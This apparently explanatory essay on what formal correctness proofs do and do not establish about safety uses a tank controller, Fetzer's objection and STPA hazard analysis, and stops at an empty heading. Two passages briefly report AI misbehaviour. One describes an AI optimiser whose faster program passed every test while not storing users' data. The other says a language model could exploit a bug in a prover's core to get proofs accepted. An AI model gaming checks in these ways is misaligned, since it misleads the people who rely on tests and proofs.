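# Software correctness proofs and the probability of unsafe behaviour: what formal verification does and does not establish about safety

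## What a correctness proof claims and what a safety claim needs

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to show that software or hardware meets a written specification. Engineers have applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and processor designs. Safety engineering requires a different kind of claim. A regulator who licenses a reactor or an airliner wants grounds to believe that the whole system, including its machinery, operators and surroundings, will harm people rarely enough, a standard usually expressed as a number. Many such systems now contain software, so engineers have to connect the two kinds of claim, but they don't fit together easily. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) notes that claims about systems are usually probabilistic, and that it is not obvious how the absolute claims of formal verification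 can support them.

### A three-line program and its proof

Take a program that receives two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger:

```
if a ≥ b
then return a
else return b
```

A specification is a formal statement of what the software must do. For a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, three conditions are enough: the result is at least a, it is at least b, and it equals one of the two. Without the last condition, a program that returned |a| + |b| would also meet the specification. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a sample file for the programming language Dafny, uses the same idea for a list of any length, requiring that the result belong to the list and that nothing in the list exceed it.

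The proof has one case for each branch. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which is one of the inputs and is at least as large as both a and b. Otherwise b > a, and the program returns b, which meets the same three conditions. These are the only possible cases, so a few lines of reasoning cover all of the infinitely many pairs of numbers.

In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test the multiplication instruction on a machine at his university for every possible input. The machine stored numbers in 27 bits, which gives 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 multiplications a second, trying each of them once would take some 30,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Confidence that the multiplier works for all inputs has to come from reasoning about its internal structure.

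The proof is about a model, which is a mathematical description of the program, its hardware and its surroundings, and it covers every input that the model allows. In the argument above, a and b were ideal integers of any size, but a real computer often stores a number in a fixed number of bits. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) presents the factorial function written in almost identical text in two languages, OCaml and Haskell. For the factorial of 30, Haskell returns the right answer, about 2.7 × 10^32. OCaml returns about 4.6 × 10^17, because its ordinary integers have a fixed width and the calculation overflows. A proof that treated the OCaml integers as ideal ones could be valid for its model but would not apply to the program that actually runs.

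Proofs also rest on assumptions, which are statements about hardware, surroundings or users that the proof takes as given. The beginner's guide to Dafny gives the example of a method that takes x and y and returns x + y as "more" and x − y as "less". The specification requires "less" to be below x and "more" to be above it. Dafny rejects the program because y might be zero or negative. Once the programmer adds the precondition that y is positive, the proof succeeds. The code has not changed, but whoever calls the method must now ensure that y is positive. Dafny checks this if the caller is another Dafny method, but if y comes from a sensor or a person at a keyboard, someone has to check it by other means.

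### How people obtain proofs

In interactive theorem proving, a person builds the proof with a program called a proof assistant, such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle. The person chooses the strategy and states the intermediate results, and the assistant checks every step against the rules of a logic. The method can handle very intricate properties, but it requires a lot of skilled labour. Many assistants check all steps in a small core, so that an error elsewhere in the tool cannot make it accept a false theorem. HOL Light's core is about 400 lines long, according to Rushby. The core is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. The trusted base also includes the model of the machine and any unverified code.

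Automated solving takes over most of the proof work. The programmer writes the required conditions next to the code, a tool turns both into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a proof. Dafny and OpenJML, a checker for Java, work this way. OpenJML's tutorial includes a faulty program for finding the largest of four numbers, a, b, c and d. In one branch, b is known to be at least a and d at least c, so the program should compare b with d, but it compares b with c. OpenJML reports that it cannot establish the specification and points to the offending line. The same kind of message can appear when the code is correct but the solver fails to find a proof. Here the code is wrong, because given 1, 3, 2 and 4 it returns 3 instead of 4.

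Model checking replaces the argument with an exhaustive search. The engineer describes the system as a set of states and permitted steps between them, and the tool explores every state that those steps can reach. If a state violates the specification, the tool can usually print the sequence of steps that led there, so the method is popular for finding design errors as well as for ruling them out. It needs little human guidance once the model exists. It is hard to apply to large systems because a system with n on/off variables can have 2^n states. Modern tools process large groups of states in a single operation, but engineers often still have to check a simplified design instead of the full program.

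"Formally verified" can therefore mean very different things. Rushby points out that the proof may be about an abstract algorithm, a design model or the executable code, and that the property proved may be anything from the absence of crashes to full agreement with a detailed specification.

### Hazards, demands and hours

Suppose the three-line program is part of a reactor's protection system. It picks the higher of two temperature readings, and the system shuts the reactor down when that reading passes a limit. An engineer has to start from the plant to say what would make this arrangement safe.

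The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a widely taught method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A release of radioactive material is a hazard in this sense. Whether it kills anyone also depends on the wind and on where people live, which the designers do not control. Under this definition, a failed brake or a leaking hydraulic line is only a possible cause of a hazard. An unsafe state is any state in which a hazard is present, whether or not the software's specification mentions it.

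How engineers measure the danger depends on how the system works. A protection system may wait years before it has to act, so the natural measure is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that the requirement for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was one in a thousand. If such a system faced one demand a year, it would fail on average once in a thousand years. Flight-control software, by contrast, runs throughout the flight, so engineers give it a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. For the most critical functions, the figure is one failure in a billion hours.

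### Why software that never wears out has a probability of failure

Giving a relay a failure rate is uncontroversial, because relays corrode and break, and two from the same batch will fail at different times for reasons too fine to track. Engineers call these random hardware failures. Software does not corrode, and its failures come from faults in the requirements, design or code. These failures are systematic. The standard definition, which Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) takes from the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, describes a failure related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which people can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar. Replacing a burnt-out relay restores the system, but a fresh copy of a faulty program contains the same fault.

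Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that some software experts once argued against applying probability to software. In their view, software fails systematically, so a "reliability" for it is meaningless.

The faulty program for the largest of four numbers shows what is wrong with the argument. Given 1, 3, 2 and 4, it always returns 3. It fails only when d is the largest number and b the second largest. If four different readings arrive in random order, that happens in 2 of the 24 possible orderings, so the chance of failure is one in twelve. If the readings always arrive sorted, in either direction, the program never fails. If the fourth sensor is at the hottest point of the plant and the second at the next hottest, it fails nearly every time. The probability of failure therefore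 depends on the operational profile, the distribution of circumstances that the system meets in real use, even though the program's response to each circumstance is fixed.

Littlewood points out that "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure, and that the timing of failures in operation is still uncertain. Littlewood cites a study by Adams of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rarely triggered that each would show up roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

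Bishop and colleagues describe this view as widely agreed, but some specialists still object. Leveson and Thomas hold that failure events can be assigned probabilities only if they are stochastic, and that the failures of software and human operators are not. The four-number example contradicts the strict form of this objection, since a probability plainly exists once the operational profile is fixed. But the objection is partly reasonable, because the one-in-twelve figure depends on both the program and its surroundings, and an engineer who does not know the surroundings does not know the figure. Littlewood accepts this, and adds that no method then available could use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether anyone can get the evidence needed for a trustworthy number for a new system.

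### The two claims side by side

A correctness proof for the reactor program and a safety claim for the reactor would look something like this:

- Every behaviour of the model satisfies the specification S, given the assumptions.
- The chance of harm per hour of operation is below p.

The correctness proof concerns a mathematical object, so its truth does not depend on where or whether the program is installed. The safety claim concerns a particular plant with its sensors, wiring and staff, and moving a sensor can make the claim false even if the code stays the same.

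A correctness proof covers every case in its model, so it rules out even rare exceptions, but it gives no information about how often anything happens. A safety claim is about how often failures happen, and it can hold even if some do. A program with known faults may therefore be acceptable if the triggers are very rare or a second system backs it up. A fully verified program can still be part of a dangerous plant if the hazard comes from something the specification or the model leaves out.

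Correctness claims and safety claims are also refuted by different evidence. A single counterexample refutes a correctness claim, however improbable it is. If one pair of integers made the program return the smaller number, the theorem would be false even if no reactor ever produced that pair. A single failure is much weaker evidence against a claimed probability, because a protection system whose probability of failure on demand is exactly one in a thousand has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in a thousand independent demands. Ten failures would be strong evidence against that figure, since such a system would fail that often in only about one in ten million runs of a thousand demands. The theorem may still be true after an accident if the events that caused the accident lay outside the model.

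Most people care about the safety claim. Rushby wrote in another paper that the world at large "cares little for verified software" and wants systems that do their jobs well and deserve trust. The value of a correctness proof for safety therefore depends on how much of the gap between the correctness claim and the safety claim other work can close.

### Verification and validation

Engineers divide that work into verification, which checks that the product conforms to its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification and the model fit the real need and the real world. A correctness proof is the most thorough kind of verification, but by itself it does not validate the specification or the model.

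For the reactor program, the proof establishes that the output is the larger of two readings. The requirement, meaning what people want to be true in the world, is that the reactor shuts down before the core overheats. The proof holds whether or not the larger reading is the right quantity for that purpose. If one sensor sticks at a high value, the rule will shut the reactor down unnecessarily. If both sensors are too far from the hottest part of the core, it may shut the reactor down too late. People who know the plant have to use measurements and trials to judge whether the rule is suitable.

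The same gap exists in ordinary administrative software. Bernardi and colleagues describe a failure in UK breast-cancer screening that came to light in 2018, after many women had missed their final routine invitation. The official report traced the failure to a mismatch between how the national service specifications expressed age and how the computer system defined it. A proof could have shown that the software applied its own definition correctly despite this mismatch.

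Logic can help with validation. Rushby recommends "challenging" a specification by trying to prove things that ought to follow from it, and by checking that attempts to prove things that ought not to follow fail. An unexpected result in either case shows that the specification does not match what was intended. But deciding what ought to follow requires knowledge of the plant. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2016), a common position of regulators from several countries, similarly holds that an assessment must examine how people specified, designed and wrote the code, as well as verifying and testing the finished code.

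## How a complete proof can leave an unsafe state reachable

The reactor program compares two readings and stops, but most control software runs in a loop, acting on machinery that keeps changing. Proofs about such software usually concern reachable states. As in model checking, the model is a set of states with permitted steps, or transitions, between them. A correctness proof shows that every state reachable from a starting state satisfies the specification, S.

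The usual method is induction. The engineer shows that every starting state satisfies S, and that every transition from a state satisfying S leads to another state satisfying S, so S holds after any number of steps.

To conclude that the real system never enters an unsafe state, the engineer needs two further premises:

- S excludes every hazard, so that no state satisfying S is unsafe.
- The model represents every real behaviour, so that whatever the real system does, some sequence of model states matches it.

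The induction proves that every reachable model state satisfies S. It follows that the real system never enters an unsafe state if every state it enters matches a reachable model state and no state that satisfies S is unsafe. The induction proves neither of these premises, since it only relates the model to S.

A safety proof about a model holds for the real system if the model includes everything the real system can do. The model can allow behaviour that the real system cannot produce, although this may make the proof harder to find. If the model leaves out real behaviour, that behaviour could lead to an unsafe state despite the proof.

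### A tank that overflows despite its proof

Suppose a tank overflows when its level passes 100. At each step a controller reads a level sensor, shuts the inlet valve if the reading is 90 or more, and otherwise leaves the valve open. In the model, the reading equals the level and the valve responds at once. The level rises by at most 5 per step while the valve is open and does not rise while it is shut. The tank starts below 90, and the specification requires the level to stay below 95.

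The starting level is below 90, so it is below 95. Suppose the level is below 95 at some step. If it is 90 or more, the valve shuts and the level does not rise, so it stays below 95. If it is below 90, it rises by at most 5, so it also stays below 95. By induction the level is always below 95, which leaves a margin of 5 before the tank overflows.

This proof covers every starting level below 90 and every pattern of inflow up to 5 per step, for as long as the system runs. The tank can still overflow in at least four ways.

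Suppose the sensor reads 12 too low. The reading reaches 90 only when the level reaches 102, so the valve can still be open just below 102, and one more step takes the level to almost 107. A tank that starts at 88 and fills at the full rate goes to 93, 98 and 103. The corresponding readings, including the first, are 76, 81, 86 and 91, so the valve shuts only after the tank has overflowed.

Even if the sensor is accurate, a slow valve can have the same effect. The level may be just under 95 when the controller signals the valve to close. If closing takes three more steps, the level can rise by another 15 and approach 110.

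A second inlet that the model omits is worse, because the level then has no upper limit. If the valve shuts on time at 94 and the second inlet adds 1 per step, the level passes 100 seven steps later and keeps rising. In the model, water enters only through the valve, so rechecking the proof would not reveal the other inlet.

Finally, the engineer might have proved a weaker specification, which requires only that the program send the "close" command whenever the reading is 90 or more. If the valve has jammed open, the program still meets this specification by sending the command at every step while water runs over the top. Even if the model of the program is perfectly accurate, S allows states in which the tank is overflowing.

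*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes how an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack on 5 October 1960. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not predicted. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would have related the program to the designers' model of the sky, which did not include radar echoes from the moon.

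### Linking the program to the requirement

Specifications that mention only commands are common because a program controls only its own outputs. A specification that programmers can meet by writing code therefore has to be about inputs and outputs.

In *The very idea of program verification*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1989) proposed keeping two specifications for any program that interacts with the world. For a program that controls airport landings, the first specification relates inputs to outputs. It might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second specification is that aircraft land safely, which also depends on working sensors, radio links and aircraft, on pilots following instructions, and on there being no aircraft outside the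 system. McCarthy thought that a theory of these conditions could sometimes let people prove that a program meeting the first specification would also land aircraft safely.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the general form of such a proof, which he and Pamela Zave developed into a framework for requirements engineering:

E, S ⊢ R

E describes what is true of the environment whatever the software does. S is the specification, which Jackson restricts to events and states that the machine shares with its environment. R is the requirement, stated as a condition of the environment. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S, without further knowledge of the environment.

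Jackson illustrates this with a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at a floor, but the software can only switch a motor and read sensors, so where the car stops also depends on how the equipment behaves. A sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. A program that switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake let the car rise 12 inches, the same program would stop it almost 4 inches above the floor.

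For the tank, the pieces are:

- **E:** the reading equals the level, the valve obeys at once, the level rises by at most 5 per step while the valve is open, no water enters any other way, and the tank starts below 90.
- **S:** whenever the reading is 90 or more, the program commands the valve to close, and otherwise it leaves the valve open.
- **R:** the level never passes 100.

The induction shows that E and S together entail R. The bad sensor, the slow valve and the forgotten pipe each make part of E false. A specification about commands is therefore normal, and it does no harm as long as someone also states and checks E. People go wrong when they take a proof that the program meets S for a proof of R.

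### Contradictory assumptions

An engineer who learns about the bad sensor might add the assumption that the reading is always 12 below the level, but forget to delete the old assumption that the reading equals the level. Together they imply that 12 = 0. Multiplying both sides by one twelfth of the level shows that the level is 0, so the tank never overflows. Multiplying by 500/12 instead gives 500 = 0, so the level is also 500. A proof checker would accept both arguments because every step is valid.

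Contradictory assumptions outside arithmetic also make every statement provable. If the assumptions include P, then "P or Q" follows for any statement Q, and if they also include "not P", Q must be true. No behaviour satisfies contradictory assumptions, so a proof that every behaviour satisfying them is safe covers no behaviours, which makes it one kind of vacuous proof.

A complete proof can also leave an unsafe state reachable because its specification rules nothing out. "The level is either above 100 or not above 100" is true of every tank, including one that is overflowing. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people used to assume "formally verified" software had been proved to have non-trivial properties, because the work was backed by researchers' reputations and peer review. AI has since increased the volume of proofs far beyond what such scrutiny can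 handle, and researchers have begun to measure how often the proofs are vacuous. Keles wants people to state which properties they have verified instead of calling the whole system verified.

### What the proof does to the probability of harm

Let A be the statement that all the assumptions hold over some period, say a year, and let H be the event that the hazard occurs in that period. If engineers have proved that A excludes H, then H can occur only when A fails. An event that can occur only when another one does cannot be more probable than it, so:

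P(H) ≤ P(A fails)

The same result comes from splitting the probability into two cases:

P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | A fails) × P(A fails)

The proof makes the first term zero. In the second term, P(H | A fails) is at most 1, so the sum is at most P(A fails).

To use this bound, engineers have to estimate how likely each assumption is to fail. Suppose they estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensor is wrong at some point in the year, a 1 in 500 chance that the valve is slow, and a 1 in 2,000 chance that water enters some other way. If these are the only assumptions in doubt, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum, 3.5 in 1,000, whether or not the failures are independent.

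The bound may be far too pessimistic, because an assumption can fail harmlessly. If the sensor reads 3 too low, the assumption that the reading equals the level is false, but the level still stays below 98. If the sensor reads d too low and the valve closes k steps late, the level stays below 95 + d + 5k, so the tank is safe as long as d + 5k is at most 5. If the valve closes on time, the engineer need only assume that the sensor reads no more than 5 too low. That weaker assumption is more likely to be true, so the bound on the hazard falls. Both faults use up the same margin of 5. A reading 3 too low is harmless on its own, and so is a valve that closes one step late, but together they allow the level to approach 103.

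So the proof moves the uncertainty into A and does not remove it. This can be very useful, because people can calibrate a sensor and time a valve but cannot test a controller on every possible sequence of readings. Other assumptions are harder to quantify. No catalogue lists a failure rate for "Nothing else feeds the tank", so someone has to inspect the pipes and make a judgement. A also has to include the assumptions that the proof tool is sound and that the running code matches the code in the proof. If the assumptions contradict one another, A is certain to fail, and the upper bound on the probability of the hazard is 1, which rules nothing out.

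### Rushby's hazards to verification

What can go wrong with A in practice? Rushby lists three hazards to the guarantees that formal verification offers.

Engineers may misunderstand the requirements or the assumptions about the system before anyone writes them in logic. Rushby thinks this is the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. But he expects people to use the strongest forms of verification on small programs that monitor or back up a more complex system. Such programs take their requirements directly from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe. An error in the safety case undermines the certification of everything, so he places this hazard outside formal verification. That makes sense for assessing a piece of software, but an estimate of P(H) for the tank still has to include the chance of such an error.

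Another hazard is that engineers understand the requirements, assumptions or design but formalise them badly. Rushby divides this into three cases, each with its own remedy:

- **The formal statements are inconsistent.** Engineers can avoid this by building everything from definitions that cannot introduce a contradiction. Where they need assumptions, they can exhibit a mathematical structure that satisfies all of them at once. For the tank, a single complete run that obeyed every assumption would be enough. No such run exists if the reading must both equal the level and be 12 below it.
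- **The statements are consistent but wrong.** Besides challenging them with consequences that ought to follow, engineers can run some of them as programs. When researchers put a number of specifications in Z, a mathematical notation, through mechanised analysis, most turned out to contain flaws. A flaw matters only if the proof relies on it, however. Other people have found errors in Rushby's own specifications, and none of them invalidated his theorems.
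- **The formal work has gaps.** Different tools may interpret the same notation differently, or a programmer may introduce a fault while translating a verified design into C. A proof may also treat a square root as exact when the computer rounds it. Rushby recommends extending the formal analysis as far as is practicable and then running tests on the real machine, including tests generated from the most detailed formal specification.

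The remaining hazard is an unsound tool that accepts a false theorem. Besides keeping the trusted core small, developers can have the prover write a log for a separate, simpler checker to verify, and they can verify the checker too. HOL Light's core has been proved sound in a stronger version of the same system, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a sound prover from proving its own soundness.

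Rushby ranks errors in formalisation as the greatest concern, followed by incompleteness, with unsound tools a distant third. He leaves out mistaken requirements, for the reason above, and inconsistency, because technical methods can eliminate it. He bases the ranking on personal experience but turns it into a rough numerical budget. In his experience, every major verification system had had flaws, but he knew of no false theorem that had entered wider use.

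Rushby was writing in 2009, when people using provers generally wanted their theorems to be true. Keles reports that discussions of new proofs in Lean now consider whether a language model could have exploited a bug in the prover's core, and that a separate tool for validating such proofs is becoming standard. An automated search for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find such a bug than an honest mathematician is. Unsound tools may therefore deserve more concern than Rushby gave them, at least when an AI has written the proof and nobody has checked it independently.

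### Fetzer's objection and the replies

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that these problems are not just practical. He was criticizing a view associated with Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012) collects statements in which Hoare called programming an exact science and said that people could in principle discover all the consequences of executing a program in any given environment "by means of purely deductive reasoning".

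Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that the word "program" covers both an algorithm, which is a logical structure that people can reason about deductively, and a program running on a machine, which causes physical events. People can learn how physical things behave only by observing them, and observation never gives complete certainty. Fetzer concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable method for guaranteeing how programs perform "is not even a theoretical possibility".

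Ten researchers responded angrily in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he had attacked a straw man, since verification researchers did not aim at an absolute guarantee about physical hardware. Fetzer answered that he was attacking Hoare's stated position. He also denied having called verification useless, saying he had claimed that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

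The record partly supports both Fetzer and his critics. Hoare did write the sentence about deduction, but in another passage that Rapaport collects, he acknowledged that confidence in a fully verified system would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". This caveat places physical failure outside the proof, as Fetzer's critics said, but it doesn't mention the sensor, the valve or the second pipe.

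Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reports that other critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, replied that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that Fetzer's objection about the gap between logic and machines hardly matters. They wrote that denying any useful relation between the two would amount to denying that physical science is possible, and they saw verification as a science that makes very accurate predictions. Barwise also reports that Dobson and Randell agreed with Fetzer that nobody can prove that a program will execute correctly, but took a correctness proof as evidence that certain kinds of error are absent.

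The logician Barwise thought both camps tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. A theorem applies to the world only to the extent that its model fits. This is true of all applied mathematics, and engineers still use mathematics to design bridges. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and understand them well. He worried more about the surroundings and the users, which are much harder to model. He therefore distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of the whole computer system, which also requires the right algorithm for the real task. On this view, most of the doubt about the tank concerns the sensor and the pipes, and much less concerns the processor.

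Ladkin (2019) gave a much shorter reply in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Ladkin argues that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that any program meets it, including a program on a physical machine, so verification is possible. This refutes the literal claim that nobody can verify a running program. But the proof is vacuous, and Fetzer was concerned with guarantees about what machines do. Ladkin adds that someone must also check that the specification is right.

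Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's point is an objection only to the claim that verification makes testing unnecessary. McCarthy came close to claiming this in 1989, when he wrote that the goal was "to eliminate testing the program on cases", although he also listed ways a verified program could still fail, such as a faulty machine or an incorrect compiler. Current practice is closer to Paulson's view. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, told him that they still test code that the proof takes as an assumption, configurations it does not cover, and timing. They even test verified code, to check that its interface is what they intended.

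Fetzer's argument also applies to testing, since a thousand successful runs do not make it logically certain that the next will succeed. Colburn, in *Program verification, defeasible reasoning, and two views of computer science*, argues that any demonstration that a physically running program is correct, whether by test or by proof, uses reasoning that later evidence could overturn.

Fetzer is right that P(A fails) in the inequality is never exactly zero for a physical system. But a safety claim only requires this probability to be low enough, and his argument gives no reason to think it is high.

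### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI coding agents, distinguishes three gaps. The requirement gap is between what people want and what they have written down, and the model gap is between the assumed environment and the real one. These two correspond closely to the two premises that a safety conclusion needs beyond the proof. The third, the evaluation gap, exists when a test suite or other check accepts a program that violates the written requirements even in the assumed environment. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap and leaves the other two unchanged.

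In one example, an AI optimiser had to speed up a program for storing and retrieving data. It made the program about six times faster, and the result passed every correctness test but did not store the data. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program kept only the starting number from which it could regenerate them. The failure involved two gaps, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. Nobody had written down that the program must preserve whatever values its users supply, which is a requirement gap, and the test data were unlike real data, which is a model gap.

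Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can certify that either gap is closed when a system operates in an open, changing world. People cannot state everything they want, because much of it is tacit and they discover some of it only by seeing what a system does. A procedure that predicted their judgements from past ones could match every recorded case and still be wrong about a new one. The model cannot be checked against a complete description of the environment, because that description would be another model, and reasoning inside it could not show that it left nothing out. Adding the second pipe to the tank model does not show that there is no third. Testing every case in the real world is too slow and dangerous, and the world may change afterwards.

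Gaps in the requirement and in the model of the environment can both be closed when the requirement and the environment are tightly limited. For example, an 8-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and must return their sum, starting again from 0 after 255. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and ordinary logic fully describes how the circuit adds them, so a proof can close both gaps for this one property. Proving anything about the adder's timing, power consumption or behaviour when hot would need new requirements and a larger model.

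The argument about certification is convincing, but it sets the same high standard as Fetzer's. A gap that nobody can certify as closed may still be very unlikely to cause harm. Krentsel and colleagues recommend continually narrowing the gaps, partly through monitors that check important assumptions while the system runs. At the tank, an alarm could sound whenever the reading rises after a command to close the valve. It would detect a slow valve or a second inlet, but it would miss a sensor that always reads 12 too low, because the readings would still rise and stop as expected. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors based on the same documents as the software may share its omissions, and they advise operators to add independent measurements. For the tank, that could be a second level sensor of a different design.

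## Why safety requirements are hard to specify completely

The tank requirement was easy to write down because someone had already decided that overflowing was the danger. "Never cause harm" does not specify which events count as harm. A proof needs a condition that is true or false of every state or run in a model, and no model has a ready-made variable called "harm". People first have to name the events they want to avoid, then describe them in terms of things the system can influence.

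### From harm to a list of hazards

Leveson and Thomas describe a procedure for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first ask everyone with a stake in the system which losses they find unacceptable. These usually include death and injury, and may also include pollution, a failed mission or leaked data. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses and invert each one to get a constraint. For example, the hazard "two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation" becomes the constraint "aircraft must keep the minimum separation".

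A safety requirement that banned everything that could lead to harm would be useless. An aircraft in flight can crash if conditions are bad enough, but Leveson and Thomas do not list "aircraft in flight" as a hazard, because preventing it would leave no reason to build aircraft. They also tell analysts not to write "the aircraft enters an unsafe state", because that does not specify which states are unsafe. Listing hazards therefore requires judging which dangers to prevent and which to accept.

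The list of hazards may also be incomplete. Leveson and Thomas expect later steps of the analysis to add to it, and no step establishes that it is finished. If a specification excludes ten hazards, a proof can show that none of the ten is reachable in the model. Proving that there is no eleventh would require a formal definition of every harmful state, which the list was supposed to provide.

### Safe parts in an unsafe system

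In the handbook's introduction, Leveson argues that for many modern systems, the work can't be shortened by making each component safe and then combining them. Traditional hazard analysis splits a system into components, estimates how likely each is to fail, and combines the results. That is valid only if the components act independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and are not linked by feedback loops. Leveson thinks older electromechanical systems came close enough to meeting these conditions, but systems full of software often don't. Accidents can then result from interactions among components that have not failed and meet their own requirements.

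Leveson gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as cars on a ferry do. When the ferries docked, the rental cars would not start, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of any car had failed. A proof that the device met its specification would probably have succeeded, because the problem arose only when a car was on a ferry.

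Human behaviour adds to the difficulty. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots pressed the brakes harder and for longer. An engineer would have needed to know what the pilots would see and how they would react to predict the load on the pedals.

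Under Leveson's argument, proofs about components are still useful, because a proved component is one less source of problems, but a set of component proofs is not a proof about the system. Leveson also reports that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. However, Leveson invented STPA, and finding more scenarios than another method does not show that none are left.

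### A control loop for aircraft brakes

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller sends commands to a process and uses feedback to update its process model, its stored representation of the state of the process. The handbook's main example is the autobrake, which slows an airliner automatically after landing. It commands the wheel brakes and receives signals from wheel-speed sensors and from switches that detect the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Its process model includes whether the aircraft has landed and whether it has stopped.

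For each command, the analysts look for four ways in which it could lead to a hazard, and turn each into a constraint:

| Problem with the command | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | No braking after landing, although the autobrake is armed | Brake after landing whenever armed |
| It should not be there | Braking during a normal take-off | Never brake during a normal take-off |
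| It comes at the wrong time | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Start braking within a set number of seconds |
| It has the wrong duration | Braking stops while the aircraft is still too fast | Keep braking until the aircraft reaches taxi speed |

Leveson and Thomas state that these four categories are provably complete, so every unsafe command belongs to at least one of them. Thomas (2020) offers templates for the constraints, such as "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E", but analysts still have to identify the circumstances that belong in place of E, and they can miss some even if the list of templates is complete.

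The analysts then ask how the controller could break a constraint. On a slippery runway, the anti-skid function can make the wheel-speed signal drop briefly to zero. If the autobrake treats this as a stop, it will not brake, and the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. This can happen even when the sensor, the brakes and the computer are all working as designed. Engineers who find this scenario can add a constraint that a momentary zero must not count as a stop.

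The flight crew is also a controller, because it can switch the braking computer off. Leaving the computer on when it is behaving abnormally can be hazardous, and so can switching it off when it is working and anti-skid braking is needed. In one scenario, the crew sees a fault warning but leaves the computer on because the operating procedures don't include an instruction to switch it off. Engineers can improve the warning, the procedures and the training, but a proof about the whole landing would have to include an assumption about how the crew responds.

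Analysts can write constraints on software directly into a specification. Abdulkhaleq developed an algorithm that translates the unsafe scenarios from STPA into linear temporal logic, a notation for describing how states may follow one another. Tools can then check a design and its code against the resulting formulas. Hazard analysis and proof therefore work well together, as long as the analysts have found the important scenarios.

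### What logicians mean by a safety property

In computer science, a "safety property" states that something will not happen, which is a much narrower idea than safety. The term comes from *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, a paper Leslie Lamport completed in 1976. Lamport contrasted it with a liveness property, which states that something must happen eventually.

Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the exact definition. Let a run be an infinite sequence of states, and let a property L be the set of runs that satisfy it. L is a safety property if:

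*For every run σ outside L, there is a number k such that every run starting with the first k states of σ is also outside L.*

Any violation of a safety property happens within finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "Never brake during a normal take-off" is a safety property because the first wrong brake command violates it. "The aircraft eventually stops" is a liveness property because, however long the aircraft has been rolling, it might still stop. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. "The aircraft stops within 60 seconds of touchdown" is violated if the aircraft is still moving when the 60 seconds are up.

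Safety properties are convenient because engineers can often prove them by the kind of induction used for the tank, and a test or monitor can catch a violation. They are also the most common kind in practice. *Specula* (2026) describes an AI tool that wrote formal models of 48 existing software systems, and 99.1 percent of the invariants it generated were safety properties.

The definition of a safety property does not refer to harm, however, so "the program never prints a capital letter" is a safety property. A limit on the failure rate, such as one failure in a billion hours, is not, because no finite run can conclusively show that a system violates it.

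A system that does nothing satisfies many safety properties. An autobrake that never sends a command will never brake during take-off, and a program that never finishes will never return a wrong answer. Deadlines rule out such systems, but only where someone has thought to specify one. For some machines, doing nothing is a reasonable fallback, and the designers of a reactor's protection system can usually treat shutdown as the safe choice. But shutting down an airliner's engines in mid-flight is itself a hazard. Even on the runway, the autobrake has to brake hard if the crew rejects the take-off and must not brake if the crew continues. A complete specification would have to give the right action in every such case.

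### Checking whether a specification pins down the output

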